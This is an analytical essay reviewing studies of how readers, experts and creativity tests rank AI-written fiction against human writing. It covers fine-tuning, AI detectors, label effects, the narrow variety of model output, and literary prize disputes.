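Three expert readers and 19 general readers then judged each pair. The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Britain and the United States, recruited online. To judge quality, readers saw only the two passages. To judge style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better captured its voice. They had to pick one passage each time and explain why in two or three sentences.

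Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, its odds of being chosen are $p/(1-p)$, and the human passage's odds are $(1-p)/p$. Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

The odds ratio is the square of the odds that readers chose the AI passage, so it makes their preference look stronger than it is. An odds ratio of 1.87 means that readers chose the AI passage 58 per cent of the time, which is well short of a two-to-one majority. The table gives both the odds ratio and the percentage.

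| Readers | AI text from | Quality: odds ratio | Quality: AI chosen | Style: odds ratio | Style: AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Prompting alone | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| General | Prompting alone | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Expert | Fine-tuned model | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General | Fine-tuned model | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the models were only prompted, experts strongly preferred the human writers' passages, while general readers saw no clear difference in style and thought the AI passages were somewhat better written. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages for both style and writing quality.

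Chakrabarty and Dhillon's count of the experts' preferences is more lopsided, with the human text preferred in 82.7 per cent of cases when the model was only prompted and the AI text in 62 per cent after fine-tuning. This is probably because they let the majority of the three experts decide each pair, which would make 82.7 per cent 124 of the 150 pairs.

### What fine-tuning changed

For the second half of the experiment, the researchers chose 30 living authors from the list of 50 and bought their complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Then they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. They left out of the training the passages that the human writers had tried to recreate. Each of the 30 copies wrote one new passage, which the researchers paired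 with all three human imitations of that author.

The experts' new preference for the AI on quality was modest. Allowing for chance, the true rate at which they chose the AI passage could be from about 52 to 63 per cent. The quality result also rests on only 30 AI passages, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted it. The experts' preference for the AI on style was much clearer.

Fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors. But this count combines both groups of readers, with seven general readers for every expert, so it mostly reflects the general readers' preferences. It doesn't show that experts preferred the AI version for nearly every author.

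The researchers attribute the reversal to the disappearance of typical AI habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. With prompting alone, the higher Pangram's confidence score for AI authorship, the less often experts chose a passage. General readers showed no such aversion, and fine-tuning removed most of it among experts.

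In the prompted passages, the frequency of clichés accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices. After fine-tuning, the figure was 1.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. But clichés and the two other features of style in this analysis together accounted for only about a quarter of the link, so the researchers hadn't measured most of what put experts off the machine-like passages.

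Models trained on more of an author's text did no better. Judging by the researchers' costs, training used roughly 1 million tokens for the author with the least text and 11 million for the one with the most. Even 1 million tokens is seven or eight books, so we can't tell from this whether one novel would be enough.

One explanation is that the network could already write this way, and fine-tuning mainly changed which character appeared. GPT-4o had probably read many of these authors during its original training. Twenty sample passages should be a strong cue for a base model, but post-training had probably made these assistants less sensitive to such cues and narrowed their style. Fine-tuning would then have undone some of the post-training. Alternatively, the model may have learned the author's habits from the new text, and a million tokens may be plenty for that. The experiment can't distinguish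 these explanations because the researchers didn't train a comparison copy on other text, such as a mixture of other good novelists.

The fine-tuned models weren't just repeating their training text. Their passages scored between 0.16 and 0.23 against the originals on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1.

### Beating an imitator is easier than beating the author

When a copy of GPT-4o trained on Han Kang's books beats a graduate student's imitation of her, that doesn't show it writes better than she does. Testing the imitation bound would require comparing the model's passages with hers, because she is the writer it learned to imitate. Readers saw the original passages only when they judged style, and nobody judged whether the AI passages were better written than the originals.

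The task may also have held the human writers back, since few novelists do their best work in someone else's voice, writing about events someone else chose. Because the instructions supplied the events, the experiment tested wording much more than invention. Asano and Bastos's *How Creative is AI writing?* puts more weight on invention by comparing only the endings of stories, using 25 Japanese stories and 58 readers with backgrounds in creative writing.

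The 28 writers were still far more skilled than the average person whose text is on the internet. Several have since won prestigious fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers. The experiment is good evidence that a model can outdo well-trained writers at a short imitation, but it doesn't show how the model compares with the best authors.

Two smaller tests compared models with published authors writing as themselves. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a public poll in which readers rated eight very short stories without knowing who had written them. The human entries were by Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron. According to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*, an AI story got the highest rating, and the AI stories were rated higher on average.

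Lawrence (2025) reports about 3,000 votes on whether a human or an AI wrote the first story, but many voters didn't finish, and the number fell to 1,129 by the later ratings. The voters chose to take part, and Lawrence warns that the people he can attract like books and tend to rate short stories lower, especially very short ones. Few of the novelists are known for writing at that length.

The other test used a story by Alberto Moravia, one of the best-known Italian writers of the twentieth century. For *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) recruited 20 volunteers at a public library in a small town in northern Italy. They read a story from Moravia's *Roman Tales* (1954) and two by GPT-4o, which Farrell had prompted to imitate the plot and style of Moravia's story. Nobody told the volunteers that AI was involved. Farrell excluded two who hadn't rated all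 three stories.

| Story | Average score out of 10 | First places, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Moravia | 6.83 | 6 |
| First AI story | 7.33 | 9 |
| Second AI story | 7.42 | 7 |

The gaps are small and could easily be due to chance, because there were only 18 readers and their scores for the same story typically varied by about two points either way. The AI stories took most of the first places, which is unsurprising because there were two of them and one by Moravia. He received six of the 22 first places, and would have received about seven if readers had chosen at random.

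The result still counts against the view that simulated characters write far worse than great authors. A reader who didn't know who wrote these stories would not have picked out Moravia's as the work of a master. One reader thought it was by an English novelist, apparently Nick Hornby, while others attributed the AI stories to Cesare Pavese and Italo Calvino. But the models had Moravia's plot to work from, and a story about Rome in the 1950s may have seemed dated to readers in 2025.

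### Longer works and newer models

None of these texts is longer than a short story. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because the models of the time couldn't keep a long narrative coherent on their own. They argue that good passages are the building blocks of a good novel, and that people can already assemble AI passages into books. But a model could match good writers on every page and still produce a poor novel, because a novel also needs things that no single passage contains, such as early events that matter to the plot 300 pages later.

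Sales figures offer indirect evidence about whole books. In *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, Holloway mentions another study by Chakrabarty, which covered more than 14,000 self-published titles and found that books with signs of AI generation sold less well than human-authored ones. The AI books may have been worse, their authors may have spent less effort on covers and publicity, or buyers may have noticed the signs and been put off.

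There is less evidence on recent models. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI. That is close to the 57 per cent in their own experiment with prompted models from 2024. The two tests used different passages and readers, so they can't show whether models improved in between.

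The StoryScope project looked at how newer models construct a plot. According to 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because it's stupid and bad*, the researchers turned 10,272 human-written stories into prompts and gave these to several models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. They then tried to tell the AI stories from the human ones by narrative features, such as the number of subplots, rather than by wording. The AI stories were more like one another than the human stories were.

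Fine-tuning on one author's sentences might therefore hide a model's habits of phrasing but leave its habits of plotting intact. A reader comparing two short passages would not notice the plotting habits. They don't necessarily make one story bad, since a plot can be enjoyable even if the model has used a similar one a thousand times. They matter more to someone who reads many AI stories, or to a literary culture with large numbers of them.

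### Why general readers and experts disagree

General readers also liked prompted AI prose in a much larger study, *Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for how engaging they were.

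With so many readers, chance variation in their ratings is unlikely to explain the difference. A bigger weakness is that there were only three human stories, too few to represent human fiction. One dull story among them would have noticeably lowered the human average.

In an earlier comparison, ChatGPT had no such lead. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as those by human authors. Whether AI fiction wins may depend on which stories the researchers choose.

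When general readers prefer AI prose, ease of reading is a likely reason. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, general readers usually cited flow, organization and clarity to explain their choices, and often wrote that one passage was "easier to follow". They mentioned emotional impact without analysing what produced it. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and whether these served the passage's meaning.

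Weisberg gives a similar explanation for her results. The AI stories usually stated their themes outright, whereas the human stories left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. Paid participants in an online study probably read each story once and fairly quickly, which gives an advantage to stories that state their themes. Writing teachers tend to consider stating the theme outright a fault.

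Farrell's library readers often praised the AI stories as fluid, clear and moving, though some found them clichéd, predictable or preachy. Many found Moravia slow or wordy, but they also praised his humour and characters. In earlier experiments with the same stories, translators and translation students had noticed grammatical errors and English turns of phrase in the AI's Italian. None of the library readers mentioned these. Farrell suggests the task may explain the difference, because he had asked the translators to look for AI text, while the library readers only had to say how much they liked each story.

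The two groups also differ in how often their members agree. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if readers agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. When readers judged quality and the AI had only been prompted, kappa was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI, two experts would pick the same passage about 77 per cent of the time, and two general readers about 55 per cent.

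If every general reader had chosen the AI passage at random 57 per cent of the time, regardless of what the passages said, any two readers would still have agreed on 51 per cent of the pairs. Their actual agreement was only slightly higher, so which AI passage was paired with which human one seems to have mattered little to them as a group. They had a small, consistent preference for the AI's style, but their individual tastes varied a great deal.

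After fine-tuning, the experts' overall verdict on quality was close to even, at 58 per cent, but kappa rose to 0.67, which means that two experts agreed about 84 per cent of the time. They must have found some of the AI passages clearly better than the human ones and others clearly worse. The general readers' overall figure was similar, at 57 per cent, but they were closer to indifferent on each pair.

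In Il Foglio's report, the psychologist Cameron Jones says that models learn to be a sort of "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to nearly everyone. This is consistent with many readers of different tastes slightly preferring the models' prose, and with the experts disliking it if they were looking for a distinctive voice.

### How labels change the ratings

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, readers didn't know who had written the texts. In the first part of the Villanova study, Sears and Weisberg told each reader, sometimes falsely, that the story was by a person or by ChatGPT. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed were by people, whoever had really written them. Il Foglio puts this gain at 3 per cent for AI stories. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), AI stories that the researchers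 had presented as human received the highest ratings.

Other experiments kept the text the same and changed only the label. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave people stories by human authors and attributed some of them to an AI. Readers were less absorbed in contemporary fiction when it was labeled as AI-written, but the effect was smaller for science fiction. The researchers had expected this difference, perhaps because a machine seems a more natural author for a story about the future. In the University of Florida report, readers similarly gave lower ratings to any story they believed was by an AI, including stories by people.

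In a series of experiments described in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, telling readers that a text was by AI lowered their ratings by 6.2 per cent on average. The researchers used poems and short stories by ChatGPT. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, they varied many things, such as the point of view, the emotional tone, and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. Nothing they tried reliably reduced the penalty, including presenting the text as a collaboration between a person and an AI.

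A penalty of 3 to 6 per cent is about as large as the AI stories' advantage in the Villanova study, so readers who know a story is by an AI may rate it about the same as a human story they would otherwise like less. The penalty also depends on readers' opinions of AI, since those with more favourable views gave higher ratings to the stories labelled as AI.

An AI label may affect how people judge a story more than how much time or money they will spend on it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a story, labelled as human-written or AI-generated, and measured how much money and effort they would spend to finish it. The Conversation's *Preferences for Human vs. AI-Generated Stories* (2025) reports that people judged the story more harshly when it had the AI label, but were willing to spend just as much time and money on it.

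Removing the label doesn't guarantee a blind comparison, because readers may guess which text is the AI's. In two further experiments, Sears and Weisberg had 905 people read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and say which was which. They were right about 39 per cent of the time in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. If the two groups were about the same size, 39 per cent is too far below half to be chance, so readers of that pair must have tended to mistake the AI story for the human one. People with experience of AI systems did better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

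It is unclear why the experts in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment strongly disliked the prompted passages that a detector could identify. Young writers in 2025 had probably seen plenty of ChatGPT's prose, so some of the experts may have recognized the AI passages and marked them down for that reason, as readers do when a label tells them a text is AI-written. The fine-tuned passages would have avoided this because they were harder to recognize. The experts may equally have disliked the clichés themselves, and would have rejected them from a human writer too. Researchers could test this by telling experts that some human passages came from a machine and seeing whether their verdicts change.

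### Whose judgment should define good writing

For some purposes, general readers are the right judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues are interested in copyright law, where it matters whether AI text could take sales from the writers whose books trained it. They regard college-educated general readers as representative of book buyers, and those readers liked AI prose even when the model had not been fine-tuned. Il Foglio goes further and calls it an aesthetic prejudice to think a story is worth more because a person's life and hard work lie behind it.

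The case for trusting the experts is that they notice more and their verdicts depend more on the text. If two general readers agree on only 55 per cent of pairs, their votes are weak evidence of which passages are good. Many qualities that experts look for, such as a theme the reader has to work out, also take more attention than a general reader in an online study is likely to give.

The experts' agreement doesn't prove that their judgment was good. Nearly all of them had learned to value similar things in similar programmes, and writers from another tradition might agree just as closely on different choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts after revealing to them that they had sometimes preferred the AI's writing. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to question their criteria, and others came to value writing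 less for the quality of the text and more for the process and intention behind it.

That last standard is reasonable for deciding what to read or why to write. Weisberg also says that writing has purposes beyond the finished product, such as self-expression and reflection. But no simulated character could meet a standard that requires a human author, so that standard can't help measure how well the character performs.

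On the text alone, experts and general readers disagree less than the first half of the experiment suggests. Fine-tuning raised the share of quality comparisons that the AI won by about 31 percentage points among experts and 13 among general readers. Both groups preferred the prose without the assistant's usual mannerisms, although only the experts had objected to them. A developer who trained a model on general readers' votes might therefore produce prose that experts also prefer, but would need far more votes, because each vote gives so little information about the passage.

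## Whether models reach the top few per cent of human writers

The LessWrong argument for mediocre characters ended with the claim that characters can't consistently match the top few per cent of human work. Blind comparisons of prose don't settle this, because they show which of two texts readers prefer, not how many people could have written a better one. To rank a model among people, researchers have to decide which people to compare it with, what task to set, who should judge the results, and whether to count its typical output or its best.

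### Above average, below the top tenth and occasionally excellent

Suppose many people each write one story, and the judges' scores are normally distributed with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The top tenth then starts at about 63. A model also writes many stories, whose scores average 55 with a standard deviation of 4.

The model's average story scores higher than 69 per cent of the people's. About one in ten of its stories scores below the human average, and about one in 40 reaches the top tenth. If the judges read 100 of the model's stories and keep the best, that story will score about 65 on average, or the 93rd percentile. One could accurately report that this model writes better than most people, that it falls short of the top tenth, or that it sometimes writes a story in the top tenth.

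Because the LessWrong claim includes the word "consistently", it is about typical output, and this model would be evidence for it. But typical output would matter little to someone who needs one excellent story and is willing to read a hundred to find it.

### Ranking models on lists of words

Most studies that rank models among large numbers of people use short tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. In the Divergent Association Task, people list ten nouns as different from one another as possible. For example, rosemary and prickle are further apart in meaning than shoes and soccer (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*). A typical answer from GPT-5-mini, quoted by Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), begins "mountain, idea, apple, justice, elephant".

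A computer does the scoring. It represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, based on the other words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. The score for $N$ words is

$$100 - 100\cdot\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of word $i$. The cosine is close to 1 for two words that appear in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words. If three words have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 between them, the average is 0.2 and the score is 80.

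*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse et al., 2026) compared models with 100,000 English speakers, using 500 lists from each model. GPT-4 and several other models released up to June 2025 beat the human average. None beat the average of the top half of people, let alone the top tenth.

The models did better than this result suggests. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average of the top half is at the 79th percentile, and the average of the top tenth is at the 96th. A model could therefore outscore three-quarters of people and still score below the average of the top half. GPT-4's average at a high temperature, 85.6, was higher than 72 per cent of the human scores. The researchers also picked out the best human lists after scoring them, but counted all of each model's lists. Some people were probably in the top tenth only because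 they had a lucky list. It would be fairer to compare the best tenth of the human lists with the best tenth of a model's.

GPT-4's rank also depends on the people in the sample. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, a 2024 study, people averaged 76.95 with a standard deviation of 6.13. If their scores were normally distributed, GPT-4's score of 85.6 would be at the 92nd percentile. The same score would be at about the 76th percentile among Zhuo and colleagues' 26,585 participants, who came from 159 countries or regions and averaged 80.86. Part of the difference may come from how the studies processed the words.

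The choice of test can matter even more. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 scored in the top 1 per cent for originality on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, an older set of open-ended exercises.

Larger models do better on the word test. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. On average, ten times as many parameters added about 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation among people, and the gains shrank as the models grew. Gains also shrank with model size when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films.

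### How much one model's answers vary

An average doesn't show how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, gave the word test to 14 models, 100 times each, and ranked each list of words against those of 8,907 people. The average list was at the 60th percentile. Three models averaged above the 80th, but individual lists ranged from below the 1st percentile to above the 99th.

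The researchers also ran the test with a prompt that gave the same instructions without naming the test. The table shows the average percentile for some of the models.

| Model | Test not named | Test named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 78 |
| Gemini Pro | 63 | 78 |
| GPT-4.5 | 71 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79 | 82 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (7 billion parameters) | 33 | 23 |

Naming the test raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the level of an average person to above three-quarters of people. In most studies, telling an assistant that it is an expert has a much smaller effect. Naming the test may help more because it refers to something specific the model has read about, including what high-scoring answers look like.

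Haase and colleagues also used the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of a common object. When Wadhwa and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini about a book, its answers included using it as a doorstop, as kindling and for pressing flowers. Haase and colleagues used a program trained to score originality to rate their models' answers, then ranked them against answers from 151 people. Every model did better than the average person, with averages between the 66th and 78th percentiles, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28 per cent) reached the human top tenth.

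On this test, the models were above average and almost never excellent. Each of the 1,061 responses seems to be a whole list, since the researchers asked for 100 uses at a time and 1,061 is far too few to be a count of single ideas. A brilliant idea hardly raises the average of a long list of ordinary ones, so the figure doesn't mean that only one idea in 350 was any good. A writer who needs one good idea would look for it in the list and ignore the rest.

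Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, found a similar pattern when they compared ChatGPT-4o with 81 psychology students on the same task. The model was more original than the less creative students but less original than the more creative ones. Its scores clustered near the students' average, and none were as high as the students' best or as low as their worst.

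In a third test, from *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) gave models a starting word and had them produce chains of 20 words, each prompted by the ones before. Someone who starts with "dog" might continue with "bark" or "cat", while a more creative person might choose a less expected word. Chains score higher when their words are further apart in meaning. The researchers compared the models with a representative sample of American adults and with professional actors, using data from an earlier study.

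| | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3457 | 0.8501 |
| Models | 0.6888 | 0.8251 |

The leading models did about as well as the general public, and the actors did better than both. The gap between the best person and the best model is small, and a group's best score depends partly on its size. The gap at the bottom is much larger, because no model did nearly as badly as the weakest people. This helps explain how models can have a respectable average even if none of them is exceptional.

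### When random words win

A high rank on a creativity test is weak evidence of creative ability if a program with no such ability can rank higher. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) drew ten nouns at random from a dictionary database, scored them on the Divergent Association Task, and repeated this 500 times. No family of models had a higher average score than the random lists at any temperature they tried.

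The researchers used a newer method of measuring word similarity, because the usual one can inflate the scores of lists with rare words. With the usual method, they ranked the models in the same order as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had. When they asked the models to maximize their score, most did better than under the normal instructions.

The test is still useful for people. They can't pick nouns at random from a mental dictionary, so a person who gets a high score has probably searched widely through what they know. People's scores also correlate with their results on other creativity tests. A model can get a high score by choosing words more randomly. Raising the temperature did increase GPT-4's score, although Nakajima and colleagues found no consistent effect of temperature across models. The same score can therefore be evidence of creativity in a person but not in a model.

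Their proposed replacement adds a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from one another, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns do badly on this version because most are unrelated to the cue. Smaller models often got the best scores, while more advanced ones chose words that were more relevant but less varied. Zhuo and colleagues found nearly the opposite with the original test, so even the ranking of the models depends on whether relevance counts.

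Another problem, which Wadhwa and colleagues point out, is that models have often seen standard test items during training, while most people taking the tests have not. One such test asks for a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "swiss" and "cake". GPT-5-mini got 86 per cent of these questions right, but it may have read the answers during training rather than worked them out.

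Some evidence suggests that the tests are relevant to writing. Across 30 models, Qiu and Hu found a correlation of 0.74 between scores on the association chains and creative writing rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models. But the scores also had a correlation of 0.66 with the site's overall rankings, so much of the correlation with creative writing may reflect general ability.

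Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had models write haikus and film synopses, and measured how much the words in each text varied in meaning. The human texts scored higher than those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers note that the human writers were probably skilled, unlike the general public who took the word test. The measure has the same weakness as the word test, because a synopsis that wanders from subject to subject could outscore a coherent one. These tests are reasonable evidence that models avoid the worst human performances, but poor evidence of where a model would rank among novelists.

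### One good story and a hundred similar ones

In the word test, the models also repeated the same words across lists far more than people did. More than 90 per cent of GPT-4-turbo's lists contained "ocean", and 70 per cent of GPT-4's contained "microscope". People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of their lists. The scores don't reflect this repetition because each list is scored separately, and "ocean" is a good choice in any one list even if the model has already used it hundreds of times.

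Stories have the same problem. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), six contributors worked on each story in turn. One planned it, one wrote it, and the others reviewed and revised it over two rounds. Some groups were all people and others were all copies of GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model. Readers without specialist training rated the stories for creativity, and the researchers measured how much stories written from the same prompt differed in meaning.

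| | All human | All AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, out of 7 | 4.35 | 5.10 |
| Difference between stories | 0.53 | 0.19 |

In two AI chains, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. The stories differ mainly in the character's background. Either might impress a reader who saw only that one, and each reader in the study rated only eight stories, written to various prompts. An editor who received a hundred stories like these would soon stop reading those about a lost daughter.

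Wadhwa and colleagues use a formula for the value of a set of answers that captures the editor's position. Each answer contributes its quality multiplied by its distance from the most similar answer already counted. Leaving out a discount they apply to later answers, the value of a set is

$$f(u_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} f(u_i)\,\min_{j<i} d(u_i, u_j),$$

where $f$ is quality and $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's stories all have a quality of 8 and a distance of 0.1 from the nearest other story, while a group of people's stories have a quality of 6 and a distance of 0.7. One story from the model is worth 8 and one from the people 6. Ten stories from the model are worth 15.2, and ten from the people are worth 43.8. The model wins every comparison between single stories and loses badly as soon as anyone wants a collection.

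In *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models leave out only bad ideas, using college admissions essays, unusual uses for objects, and solutions to a problem between people. They grouped AI answers into clusters of similar ideas and measured how far each human answer was from those clusters. Uses for a brick, for instance, often involve building something or weighing something down, while an answer far from those clusters might be to break the brick up to make dye or to stack bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga".

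The models rarely produced some of the good ideas that people had. Human answers that AI rarely gave did better than the other human answers on five of nine measures, including the creativity of the essays and the originality of the solutions, and there was no clear difference on the other four.

Moon and colleagues also found that people's more unusual answers tended to get higher creativity scores. Among AI answers this link was weak or absent, and for the object task it was slightly reversed. The researchers attribute this to a model's ability to express a few common ideas in varied language, which raises the score of each answer without adding to the range of ideas.

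When Moon and colleagues repeated the brick test with one set of answers from each of 66 different models, the people still covered a much wider range. The gap is therefore not just a result of comparing a hundred people with one model, which may seem unfair because a hundred stories by one novelist would also have a lot in common. A publisher who replaced a hundred writers with 66 models would still lose variety.

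A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 would vary as much as its source writers do, including in their bad ideas, so imitation alone can't explain the narrowing. It must have another cause, such as post-training on people's preferences or sampling that favours likely words, both of which Moon and colleagues mention. Both also help raise the average quality of answers, so a developer who wanted more variety might have to accept more bad stories.

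### What literary prizes can show

Prizes have two advantages over these tests. The entrants are trying to write something excellent, and the judges compare whole stories across a large field. A winner among 2,000 entries is in the top 0.05 per cent of that field in the judges' opinion, and a sample of 151 people is too small to measure a rank that high. But the entrants aren't a random sample of writers, and the best writers may not enter.

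Japan's Hoshi Award, named after the science-fiction writer Shinichi Hoshi, allows entrants to use AI. In 2026 it received 2,107 entries, 491 of them partly made with AI, and three of the four winners in the general division had used AI.

AI-assisted entries made up 23 per cent of the total. If they had been just as good as the others, and had made up the same share of the general division, the chance that three or more of the four winners had used AI would have been only about 4 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that the AI-assisted entries were stronger at the top, though four winners is a small number. The better writers may have been more likely to use AI, so the result isn't evidence that AI made the entries stronger. Only three of the 491 AI-assisted entries were among these winners, so the result applies to the best of them and not to the typical one.

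Elsewhere, arguments about prizes have mostly concerned whether writers used AI without saying so. In 2026 there were disputes over the winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, a Harper's Bazaar UK competition and the Caine Prize for African Writing. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports that allegations also led to a first-time novelist's withdrawal from the Goncourt, France's top literary award, and that the novelist denies using AI.

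The Caine Prize case shows that an allegation of AI writing can be weak evidence. Soon after the award, The Atlantic reported that the detector Pangram had classified the winning story as AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that Pangram exempted only an excerpt from another author's poem. The writer denied using AI and said the story drew on his own family's life.

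The prize's trustees then reviewed the evidence. They interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator examined the data stored in the author's drafts. The Caine Prize's *Press* page describes four successive Word documents, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The trustees found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the award stands. They added that detectors alone are not a reliable way to tell who wrote something.

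Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag some human writers' work if it were run on enough stories. Suppose a detector catches every AI story and wrongly flags one human story in 500. If journalists run it on 1,000 prizewinning stories, ten of them by AI, it will flag those ten and about two human ones, so about one in six of the accused writers will be innocent. False accusations may also fall more heavily on some groups of writers than on others. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) notes that all the authors accused in that year's scandals were nonwhite, which has led people to ask whether bias played a part.

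Any comparison should therefore count the Caine winner as human writing and leave out work whose authorship is still in dispute. The disputes show that some readers find it plausible that AI could win a major prize, but not how good the models are.

### What the person contributes

Even when a prize winner openly used AI, it's hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the model. The person may have supplied the plot, rejected dozens of drafts and rewritten the ending, or may only have asked for help with a title. Even if nobody changes a word, choosing the best of many drafts can yield a story far better than the model typically writes, so the prize partly reflects the person's judgment.

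Li and colleagues had people take over one job in an otherwise automated chain. When people wrote only the plans, the stories were more varied and kept the AI chains' high creativity ratings, even though the model did all the writing and revising. When people did the revising, the stories also became more varied, but their creativity ratings fell. So a person's contribution can matter a great deal even if they write few of the final words. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and people who enter literary competitions are probably better at both planning and revising.

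The organizers of a writing prize could test the LessWrong claim by entering 100 unselected, unedited stories from a model among the human ones and publishing each one's rank. If most of them finished in the top few per cent, the model would be writing consistently at that level, at least compared with the people who entered. The organizers would also need to decide whether each judge should read one of the model's stories or all 100, because a judge who had already read one story about a lost daughter might give the next one about a lost daughter a much lower mark.
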